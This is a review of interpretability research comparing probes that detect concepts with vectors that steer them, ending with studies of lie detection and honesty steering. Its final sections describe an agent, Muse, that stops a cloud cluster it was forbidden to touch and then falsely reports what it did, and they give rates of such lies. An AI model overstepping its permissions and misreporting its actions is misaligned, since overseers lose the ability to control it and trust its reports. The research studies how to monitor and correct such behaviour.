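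Billa tested accessibility on 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, and the steering effect was the increase in the probability of the target answer. In five models, Billa compared each family's highest accessibility at any layer with its largest steering effect. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the families in the same order, was between 0.86 and 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the continents had an accessibility of 0.41 and an effect of 0.198, while "dangerous" and "safe" had an accessibility of zero and an effect of 0.001.

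The final conversion C from activations to logits is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector d to an activation h gives C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d). The vector helps if C(d) gives the target token a high logit. If the correct answers already stand out under C, the difference between their average activations probably points towards the right tokens.

Steering may have little effect at a layer where a probe works well. Billa trained logistic regression probes that were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. On sequences such as days and months, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probes' accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the steering target "November" as their answer. If the probe's task was to pick these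 out, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 98% of the time.

Some of the correlation between accessibility and steering comes from families where both are close to zero. Among families with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. Accessibility was also low on prompts that the model answered wrongly, so a low value may only mean that the model doesn't know the answer. Steering can also fail when accessibility is moderate. Even and odd numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd" in C(d), and steering had almost no effect.

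The logit lens also skips the remaining layers, which the Jacobian accounts for. It may therefore miss a middle-layer direction that doesn't yet resemble any output token but that later layers convert into one.

### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Sparse autoencoders show the same difference between reading and steering. Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction that an engineer can add to the residual stream. People usually choose features for steering by the texts that activate them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares those texts with the features' effects on the output.

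Both scores use the 20 tokens with the highest logits when the logit lens is applied to a feature's direction. The input score is, of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, the share that appear on this list. The output score is how much amplifying the feature while the model processes "In my experience," raises the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, weighted by that token's rank. Features with high input scores are called input features, and those with high output scores are called output features.

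Among 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, the input score and output score were rarely both high. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Moderate steering with it did not visibly change the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

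Arad and colleagues report that, after they removed features with low output scores, their scores on a benchmark of steering methods were two to three times as high as previously published results. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the benchmark score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filter helps to choose among features, but it can't supply an output feature for a concept that has none. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that another output-based criterion, the change in the model's confidence about the next token, selected better features on three models.

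Even a feature that clearly affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the logits rarely followed one direction. The changes varied most for features involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt, where the right output depends on which word the prompt contains.

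### What these measures miss for honesty

The three-factor formula describes small pushes, but steering often requires large ones. In the example with three tokens, the formula predicts an effect of +0.15 on "skipped" for a push that raises its logit by 1 and that of "slow" by 2. At this strength, the probability of "skipped" rises from 0.30 to 0.38, but at three times the strength it falls to 0.13 because "slow" gets most of the probability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall like this in a simplified model steered with the mean difference, and reports the same pattern in real language models.

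Choosing the tokens is a more serious problem for honesty. A list of words can represent a topic such as hair reasonably well, but no fixed list represents honesty. The honest word is "skipped" when the model skipped two tests and "passed" when it ran them all successfully. A vector that always promotes "skipped" would score well with r = (0, 1, 0) but would produce false confessions when the model had skipped nothing. The company could choose r separately for each report, but it would first have to know whether the model had skipped any tests.

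Honesty also depends on the whole answer. The model may write "skipped" and later claim that it ran the tests, or it may mention one omission and hide the other. Shafran and Geva extend their formula by adding up the effects on several later tokens, but they hold the original continuation fixed, while in actual use one different word can change everything that follows.

The formula can still help with longer texts. Shafran and Geva used it to predict where in a text a push would have the largest effect, and steered only at the top quarter of positions. A language model rated continuations of up to 50 tokens for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The combined score was on average 44.2% higher than with randomly chosen positions. But a judge could recognise their concepts from the text alone, whereas judging the daily report requires the test logs.

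Results for single answer tokens don't always carry over to written answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers and strengths for mean-difference vectors by their effect on answers to multiple-choice questions, then had the models write freely. The effects ranked in nearly the same order on new multiple-choice questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. They carried over unevenly to the written answers, which Raj checked for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

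## How far apart are the two directions when measured side by side?

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most closely controlled comparison so far, in three models, in November 2026. With side effects held equal, the direction that best detected true answers had between a fifth and two thirds of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the gap was large, small or absent depending on the texts they used. Other experiments from 2023 to 2026 also show that good detection doesn't ensure good steering, but their results differ on how large the gap is and whether the mean difference is the better choice. These experiments cover true and false statements, the tone of reviews, invented names and arithmetic, but not lies or harmful requests.

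### Varying the direction at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions instead of one probe and one steering vector. They varied λ in the regularised discriminant (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which approaches the direction of the mean difference as λ grows. They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself. Because activations are far larger in some models than in others, the researchers expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

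Sadeghi and Becker used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and read and steered each model at one layer, a little under halfway through. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, whose questions come with reference answers marked true or false. They computed the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probe read the activation at the last token of a question followed by its answer. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one.

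The sentiment tests used 2,000 restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. The probe read the first 120 words of each review. The steering test gave the model the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much a push raised the odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible".

Sadeghi and Becker set the side effect K for each comparison by pushing along the mean difference by a tenth of the activation's length, or a hundredth in Gemma, and measuring K on 200 neutral sentences. They then worked out the effect of every other direction at the strength that gave the same K. The values of K were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the unit of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms), so the results describe gentle steering. With K set anywhere from a quarter of these values to four times them, the best steering direction still had a λ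 of at least 3τ in every case.

### The gap for truthfulness and sentiment

Detection was best near λ = τ in all three models and for both concepts, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the highest AUROC in each case and the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The last column repeats the steering comparison using the same texts for probing and steering.

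| Concept | Model | Highest AUROC | Relative steering effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In Llama, the mean difference raised the margin of the true answer by 0.33, which increases the ratio of the true answer's probability to that of its closest false rival by about 40%. The direction at λ = τ raised the margin by 0.07, which increases the ratio by 7%. A change in the margin does not necessarily change which answer the model gives.

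A calculation accounts for much of the gap. If behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, another direction's relative effect is its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much harder one can push along it within the budget. At the probe end, Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46. For truthfulness, this predicts relative effects of 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen. The measured effects were lower, so the rest of the push seems to have worked slightly against the true answer. In Gemma, the measured effect of 0.64 was almost twice the prediction because much of the mean difference is unrelated to truthfulness, which makes the cosine misleadingly low.

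That unrelated part also makes Gemma's mean difference a poor monitor. Its AUROC was 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, little better than guessing, so an engineer choosing a steering vector by AUROC would have discarded it. Yet steering along it raised the truthfulness margin by 0.56.

The best sentiment probe, at λ = τ or 3τ, steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect, although directions between the two steered better than either. Much of this result arose because the probe read long reviews while the steering used short prompts. When the probe read the steering prompt itself, the relative effect at λ = τ fell to between 0.22 and 0.54. These figures somewhat exaggerate the split, because the best probes for the short prompts had a λ of 3τ to 32τ and so were closer to the mean difference.

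For truthfulness, matching the texts meant leaving out an instruction that told the model to answer only if it was certain. The results for Llama and Qwen changed little. In Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the effect of the mean difference had dropped from 0.56 to 0.19. Gemma's best steering directions were at 3τ to 10τ and its best probes at 0.3τ to τ. Detection and steering still worked best with different directions, but replacing the probe with the mean difference would have made steering worse.

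Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They counted a split if the directions that steered about as well as the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the directions that detected about as well as the best detecting direction. They found a split in 59 combinations, and in 55 of these the two groups had no direction in common. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference had no effect on truthfulness. Neighbouring layers contain similar activations, so the 59 results amount to far fewer than 59 independent confirmations.

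The concept affected the size of the gap much more than whether there was one. In the Llama and Qwen layers where the mean difference steered truthfulness well enough to compare, the best probe had 16% to 70% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the range over all layers and models was 71% to 172%. For a third concept, whether the model could produce the correct answer to a trivia question at all, the range was 73% to 100% when Sadeghi and Becker steered uncertain wrong answers towards "I don't know".

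### Moving the directions to another model

A company that replaces its language model may want to keep its monitor and its steering vector instead of labelling a new set of reports. The monitor and the steering vector need different conversions. Suppose the new model represents the same two features as the old one, but the first entry of its activations is ten times as large. A steering vector of (1, 1) in the old model then becomes (10, 1) in the new one. A monitor with weights (1, 1) adds the two entries of the old activations, so it needs weights (0.1, 1) to get the same score from the new ones.

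In general, Sadeghi and Becker fit a matrix M that predicts model B's activations h_B from model A's activations h_A on neutral text, and a second matrix N that predicts h_A from h_B. A steering direction v from model A becomes Mv in model B. A probe w becomes Nᵀw, because w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B, apart from a constant.

A probe carried over in this way kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own probe's margin above an AUROC of 0.5. The mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it kept a smaller share than the probe did. Gemma's mean difference had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own vectors when converted as a push, but almost none when wrongly converted as a probe.

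This comparison is weaker evidence than the one within models. AUROC flattens out near 1, so a probe can lose much of the distance between the classes while its AUROC barely drops. Probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance, and by this measure did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Their matrices also fit the TruthfulQA answers and the reviews less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. All 12 comparisons came from the same three models.

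### Trained probes in earlier comparisons

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them. Marks and Tegmark had compared logistic regression with the mean difference in 2023. They computed both directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words. The two directions classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, but the mean difference steered the model's judgements of them more strongly. In LLaMA-2-13B, the normalised indirect effect of making false statements look true was 0.77 for the mean difference and 0.13 for logistic regression. For making true statements look false, the effects were 0.90 and 0.19.

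The gap was much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B. On false statements, the mean difference had an effect of 0.58 and logistic regression had an effect of 0.55. On true statements, logistic regression had the larger effect, 0.99 compared with 0.89.

Differences in push length may explain part of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it moved the probe's own score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. A push along the mean difference, Δμ, is therefore as long as Δμ itself, while a push along any other direction has that length multiplied by the cosine between that direction and Δμ. If the cosine was 0.25, the push along the logistic regression direction was a quarter as long as the push along Δμ.

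Choosing the best strength for each direction separately avoids this problem. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AXBENCH* for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The mean difference detected the concepts in new text with an average AUROC of 0.942, which was not statistically significantly different from a trained linear probe's 0.940.

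To measure steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with the harmonic mean, so one low rating pulled the score down sharply. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, which are both poor results. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894, and a direction trained jointly for detection and steering scored 0.543.

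The mean difference was clearly the worse monitor in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. It probably detected concepts so well in Wu and colleagues' test because the task was easier. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 there, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts, and correcting for other variation could improve detection only slightly. The steering gap remained. A good steering direction therefore need not be a worse monitor, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how well they steer.

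### Two perfect detectors with opposite effects

Invented names are an extreme case of this. For the Gemma model that made up answers about places such as Norlandia, Galeone and colleagues built two detection directions that separated invented names from real ones almost perfectly. One was the mean difference, which made refusals rarer, as described above. The other was the model's average output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "Paris". Adding this second direction cut the share of invented names that got a made-up answer from about 70% to about 40%, and the model didn't refuse any of 50 questions about real things.

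The cosine between the two detectors was only 0.11. Many directions in a 2,304-dimensional space can separate 50 invented names from 50 real ones, and perfect separation does not indicate which of them help to steer the model.

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from output weights and measured its cosine with each detector. The cosine was −0.06 for the mean-difference detector and 0.12 for the detector built from output weights. For the latter, it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have cosines of around 0.02, so the researchers interpret the result as a weak link between detection and refusal that is consistent across models.

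The choice of words offers a simpler explanation for that consistency. Each direction is the average for one list of words minus the average for another:

| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

"I" is added in both lists, "The" is subtracted in both, and "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the weight vectors of different words were equally long and perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine of (1 + 1 − 1)/√(10 × 8), or 0.11. Real weight vectors aren't perpendicular, but a cosine of 0.12 is no evidence that the models link the two concepts. The cosine of −0.06 avoids this problem on the detection side, because the mean difference comes from activations.

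The hand-picked detector also steered the model despite the low cosine. In a test with 20 invented names, the model refused 12 without steering. It refused 17 when Galeone and colleagues added the detector, and 16 when they added the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector. The difference of one answer is too small to show which is better. The researchers also tried mixtures of the two directions, including a rotation of 15 degrees from one towards the other.

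Galeone and colleagues trace the made-up answers to a mechanism that copies names. At the model's last layer, the activation for the question about Norlandia predicted the fragment "Nor" with about 99% probability. The part of the activation perpendicular to the detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it barely changed the prediction. The detection signal lowered the logits of words such as "fictional" and raised the logit of "The", which often opens a made-up answer.

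This describes what happens at the output better than it explains the failure. Copying was even more dominant for real names, so copying alone can't explain the difference between right and made-up answers. The factor of 12 is also less telling than it seems, because one twelfth of an activation's length is a strong signal for a single direction. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would contain about one forty-eighth on average.

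Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a steering direction predicts whether a behaviour can be steered, and concluded that it does not. The format of JSON output was easy to steer, even though a mean difference between wrapped and unwrapped output was almost perpendicular to the direction that removed the markers. A small Llama model with a cosine of 0.20 refused every invented name without any steering, while the Gemma models, with cosines of 0.12 and 0.13, mostly made up answers. The two behaviours differed in whether the steering direction could also detect them. Its AUROC was about 1 for the output format and about 0.7 for invented names. This result is tentative and needs follow-up, because the study covered only two behaviours and used 20 to 55 questions in most conditions.

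### When neither direction steers

When the probe steers poorly, the mean difference may not do any better. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model gets six numbers and has to reach a target using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It writes out every step and can return to an earlier one when it reaches a dead end. Because the puzzle is restricted, a program can check after each step whether the target can still be reached.

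Nwadike and colleagues found that linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC well above 0.5 early in the solution and about 0.94 by the end. They then steered with the probes' directions, with mean differences, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, testing each on 256 new puzzles. In their comparison of attention heads, the best result for the mean difference was 5 puzzles newly solved and 4 newly failed. The optimised vectors gave 5 newly solved and 3 newly failed, and steering all 22 heads with the probe directions gave 3 newly solved and 7 newly failed.

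The pushes changed the length of the solutions and how often the model went back a step, but they didn't make it better at the puzzle. So few answers changed that the test could have missed an improvement of a percentage point or two, but that is much less than one might have hoped for from the AUROC.

The likely reason is that the correct step depends on the puzzle. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, for example, the right first step is to multiply 10 by 50. A fixed vector makes the same change to the activations in every puzzle, so it can't supply the step that a particular puzzle needs. This model is also small and specialised, so it may lack general representations that larger models have.

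### Does better separation predict better steering?

Some evidence seems to contradict the split. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that steering works better where the classes are better separated. They used 38 data sets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each data set and layer they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

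SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

The numerator is the squared distance between the class averages, and the denominator is the sum of the variances of every activation entry within the two classes. The experiment then steered with the mean difference at several strengths and measured how quickly the logit of the desired multiple-choice answer rose relative to that of the undesired one.

The correlation between this ratio and the steering effect was 0.76. Controlling for differences between data sets lowered it to 0.74, as did controlling for differences between layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had found a similar relationship between the steering effect and how well examples separate along the mean difference, in Llama-2-7B on 36 data sets.

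Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest a reason, based on artificial data in which they knew the true direction of a feature. In that data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. When the classes overlap heavily, a mean difference computed from a limited number of examples contains more noise, so more of a push along it goes in directions unrelated to the feature. The length of the push may also contribute, because they steered with Δμ itself, and a longer mean difference therefore gave a longer push at the same multiplier.

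These results don't conflict with those of Sadeghi and Becker, because Bhattarai and Alhanai compared mean differences for many concepts and layers but never compared a mean difference with a probe for the same concept. Suppose that for honesty, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and a steering effect of 0.2, while the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.90 and an effect of 1. For politeness, suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and an effect of 0.05, while the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.65 and an effect of 0.3. With either kind of direction, honesty is then better separated and easier to steer than politeness. Within each trait, however, the probe is better than the mean difference at detection and worse at steering.

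The signal-to-noise ratio can't reveal such a split, because it has one value for each data set and layer, regardless of the direction. It also leaves out correlations between entries, which a probe uses. In the earlier example with two entries, the mean difference was (2, 0) and both variances were 1, so the ratio is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. If the entries are uncorrelated, the best direction for classification is the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.92. If their correlation is 0.8, a different direction is best and its AUROC is 0.99, but the ratio is still 1.

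The company could therefore use the ratio to choose a layer, or to decide which of several sets of labelled reports is likely to give a useful steering vector. To choose between a probe and the mean difference, it has to steer with both and compare the reports. Separation can also be a poor guide to steering strength across models. Llama's mean difference separated true answers from false ones better than Gemma's did, but it steered less strongly when the side effects were similar.

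## Do lie detection and honesty steering need different directions?

Four deception studies from 2026 support using separate directions for detecting lies and for steering a model towards honesty, but they don't show why. The two directions can differ in the formula used to compute them, the examples it is applied to and the token at which researchers read the activations. Two of the studies' five comparisons changed more than one of these factors at once. The choice of examples and token clearly affects steering. The formula made a large difference for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, but the four deception studies barely test its effect for lies.

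The company could use as its examples daily reports that the model wrote after being told to lie, or reports in which it lied without being told to. It could read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts the report, or at the report's tokens, as the model writes it.

Luikham compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told with and without an instruction. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) studied AI agents that act without permission and then misreport what they did. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) steered a model with directions from role-play. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. The table shows how the directions in each comparison differ.

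| Comparison | Formula | Examples | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham: spontaneous and instructed lies | same | different | same |
| Luikham: last prompt token and response tokens | same | same | different |
| Fayyazi and colleagues: lie forecaster and honesty direction | different | different | different |
| Al Zami and colleagues: trained probe and role-play directions | different | different | same |
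| Casademunt and colleagues: probe and steering vector | different | same | same |

Only Luikham's comparisons isolate one factor and measure its effect. Casademunt and colleagues changed only the formula, but they used one direction for detection and the other for steering, so their results don't show how the change affected either task. The layer can also differ. Luikham's best probes read layer 35, while the steering vectors acted on layers 19 to 32.

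### Lies with and without an instruction

Each of Luikham's prompts contains a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. In one scenario the model manages autonomous deliveries, and the fact is that a delivery needed remote human help. Some prompts also instruct the model to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit relevant information. The spontaneous prompts contain a motive instead of an instruction. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring heavy fines.

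The instruction determines the label for instructed lies. GPT-4.1 mini labeled the spontaneous lies by judging which answers were deceptive. A human rater who checked 120 answers agreed with the model 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

The probes used logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

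| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response tokens | Instructed, response tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response tokens | Instructed, response tokens | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, response tokens | Spontaneous, response tokens | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response tokens | 0.893 | 0.918 |
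| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies scored at most 0.893 on spontaneous ones, and Luikham had to train on the last prompt token to reach that. The gap was wider when the probes also had to classify the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

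Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find more obvious ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. A third possibility is that a probe trained on instructed lies partly detects the instruction, which is absent when the company's model lies about its tests.

For steering, Luikham computed mean differences, scaled them to a common length and subtracted them at every token. GPT-4.1 mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for each type of deception. The table gives average scores for vectors taken from the last prompt token and applied at a strength of 1. Larger strengths made the text noticeably worse.

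| Vector | Fabrication, spontaneous prompts | Omission, spontaneous prompts | Fabrication, prompts that order it | Omission, prompts that order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| From instructed lies | 1.3 | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| From spontaneous lies | 3.6 | 14.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 44.7–59.9 | 82.7–92.3 | 79.3–81.0 |

Luikham concludes that vectors from instructed lies transfer better, and their advantage is large on prompts that order the model to lie. On spontaneous prompts, which are closer to the company's situation, the two kinds of vector did about equally well. The instructed vector reduced fabrication slightly more, and the spontaneous vector reduced omission slightly more. Adding the instructed vector raised fabrication on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous vector raised it to 45.9. For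 omission, the spontaneous vector had the stronger effect, at 87.8 compared with 75.5.

The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so the average scores left little room for improvement. Luikham therefore looked only at the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Steering with the instructed vector made 97% of these answers honest, and steering with the spontaneous vector made 86% honest. Random directions did so for 35% on average, so many of the fabrications were easy to turn into honest answers. The sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two vectors and the random directions.

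### Reading before the answer or during it

The token affected steering more than the kind of lie did. The next table compares vectors for omission at the same strength. Perplexity measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so a higher number means a larger side effect.

| Examples | Token | Omission, spontaneous prompts | Omission, prompts that order it | Perplexity |
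|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 49.7 | 79.9 | 4.8 |
| Instructed | Last prompt token | 17.4 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructed | Response tokens | 26.3 | 58.0 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous | Last prompt token | 14.0 | 40.2 | 8.5 |
| Spontaneous | Response tokens | 55.2 | 95.2 | 64.5 |

Vectors from the response tokens were less effective and did more damage. The worst of them, in the last row, lowered the judge's coherence score to 48 out of 100 for answers to prompts that order the model to omit information.

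It is fairer to compare the vectors at strengths that produce similar side effects. Steering with the response vector from instructed lies at half strength gave a perplexity of 7.0, close to the 7.3 from the prompt vector at full strength. At these strengths, the response vector's omission scores were 31.8 on spontaneous prompts and 81.4 on prompts that order omission, compared with 17.4 and 14.3 for the prompt vector. The last prompt token therefore keeps its advantage in this comparison.

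The opposite choice worked better for detection. At the last prompt token, a probe could barely tell which spontaneous prompts would lead to a lie (AUROC 0.604), but steering with the mean difference from that token cut omission from 49.7 to 14.0.

These two results are compatible. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.604 means the class averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart, which is too little for a useful monitor. But Luikham scaled all the vectors to the same length, so even a small average difference could produce a strong push. The model's answer may also not be determined before it starts writing. A monitor would then have little to detect, but a push could still change the answer.

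For instructed lies there is a simpler explanation. The honest and deceptive versions of a prompt differ only in their instruction, so the vector from the last prompt token probably represents that instruction. Adding it would be much like telling the model to lie. Consistent with this, the vector produced a fabrication score of 84.8 on spontaneous prompts, close to the written instruction's 91.0.

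Luikham also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors from the two kinds of lie at layer 35. On response tokens, it was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. At the last prompt token, it was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. The vectors from the last prompt token steered best, and each reduced both kinds of lie, even though they were nearly orthogonal at that layer. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show that only one of them can change a behaviour.

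### Several reports from the same starting point

Fayyazi and colleagues studied lies that resemble the company's problem more closely. They built 24 types of office task for AI agents with simulated tools. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, which decides whether the agent may take a certain action. In one task, the agent has to bring a cloud computing bill below $5,000 a month. It may stop a cluster of computers to do this in the authorised version, but in the unauthorised version another team has reserved the cluster and nobody may stop it.

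An agent that uses Muse, an open model with 30 billion parameters, read that it was not allowed to stop the cluster and stopped it anyway. It then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted, and the owner refused. In its final report, it wrote that the bill would stay too high because the owner had denied the request, although the log of the simulated tools shows that the cluster had already stopped.

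The matched versions make it possible to tell a forbidden action from an ordinary one. A judge model labeled each report by comparing it with the log. After knowingly breaking a rule, Muse gave a false report in 71% of cases, Qwen3.8 in 46%, and the other two models in 5% and 7%. Lack of information is not the main cause of the false reports. When the agent had asked for permission too late, inserting the true log before the report lowered the rate of lies only from 80% to 71%.

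The lie forecaster is a monitor that uses a regularised version of the discriminant to read the agent's activations just before the agent writes the report. On new episodes from three models, its AUROC was 0.745, calculated within each model and type of task so that recognising the task could not raise the score. On Muse alone, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier that read the agent's text did somewhat better overall, but not when the agent was instructed in the prompt to keep permissions out of its reasoning.

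To find an honesty direction, Fayyazi and colleagues returned Muse to the same point just before the report and sampled several reports from there. In the company's case, this would mean rewinding the model to the moment after it skipped the two tests and letting it write ten reports. Perhaps four would admit the omission and six would claim that everything passed. For each episode e, the method takes a mean difference:

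d(e) = average of honest reports − average of lying reports

The honesty direction u is the average of d(e) over 87 episodes with 876 reports, scaled to length one. Within each episode, everything before the report is identical for both groups, so it cancels out. In a mean difference across separate episodes, it might not cancel out, because the episodes with lies may involve different tasks or mistakes.

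This method can't use the last prompt token, which was Luikham's best token for steering. Every report from the same episode has exactly the same activation at that token, so d(e) would be zero. The honesty direction has to come from the tokens the model writes. The best token for steering therefore depends on how researchers choose and pair their examples.

Steering replaced each activation h in five layers with h + α·g·u, where u is the steering direction and g is the average gap between honest and lying reports along u. A strength of α = 1 therefore adds that average gap. The table shows how steering along several directions changed the share of false reports in Muse.

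| Direction | False reports without steering | False reports with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Lie forecaster, moderate strength | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Lie forecaster, highest strength | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Honesty direction, α = 8 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Honesty direction, α = 8, replication | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Random direction, same strength as the honesty direction | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The forecaster's direction did not reduce lies at any strength. Steering with an ordinary mean difference didn't work either. Muse produced a usable report in at most 37% of those cases, because it kept reflecting on its violation without addressing the user. The honesty direction is also a mean difference, so the formula alone can't explain its success. Sampling honest and false reports from the same point seems to have mattered, though the researchers also changed the strength and the point at which steering began.

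Steering with the honesty direction required a very high strength. Strengths of 1 and 2 had no effect, and a test at 4 on new episodes lowered false reports by 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. At 8, the outputs were much longer (766 tokens instead of 412 in one test), and some contained garbled text. The share of reports that openly disclosed the violation rose only from 11% to 24% in the replication, so many of the prevented lies did not become full disclosures. Steering only the reasoning that Muse writes before its report worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report, while steering only the report made Muse repeat itself.

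The cosine between the forecaster's direction and the honesty direction was −0.009, about what one would expect from two random directions. This is weak evidence that detecting and preventing lies require different directions, because the forecaster's direction was unstable. When Fayyazi and colleagues fitted the forecaster on two different parts of the data, the resulting directions had a cosine of only −0.02. A direction that varies this much would probably be nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction even if lie detection and honesty were closely related. The forecaster was also a weak monitor for Muse, so this experiment can't show whether a stable and accurate monitoring direction would steer the model.

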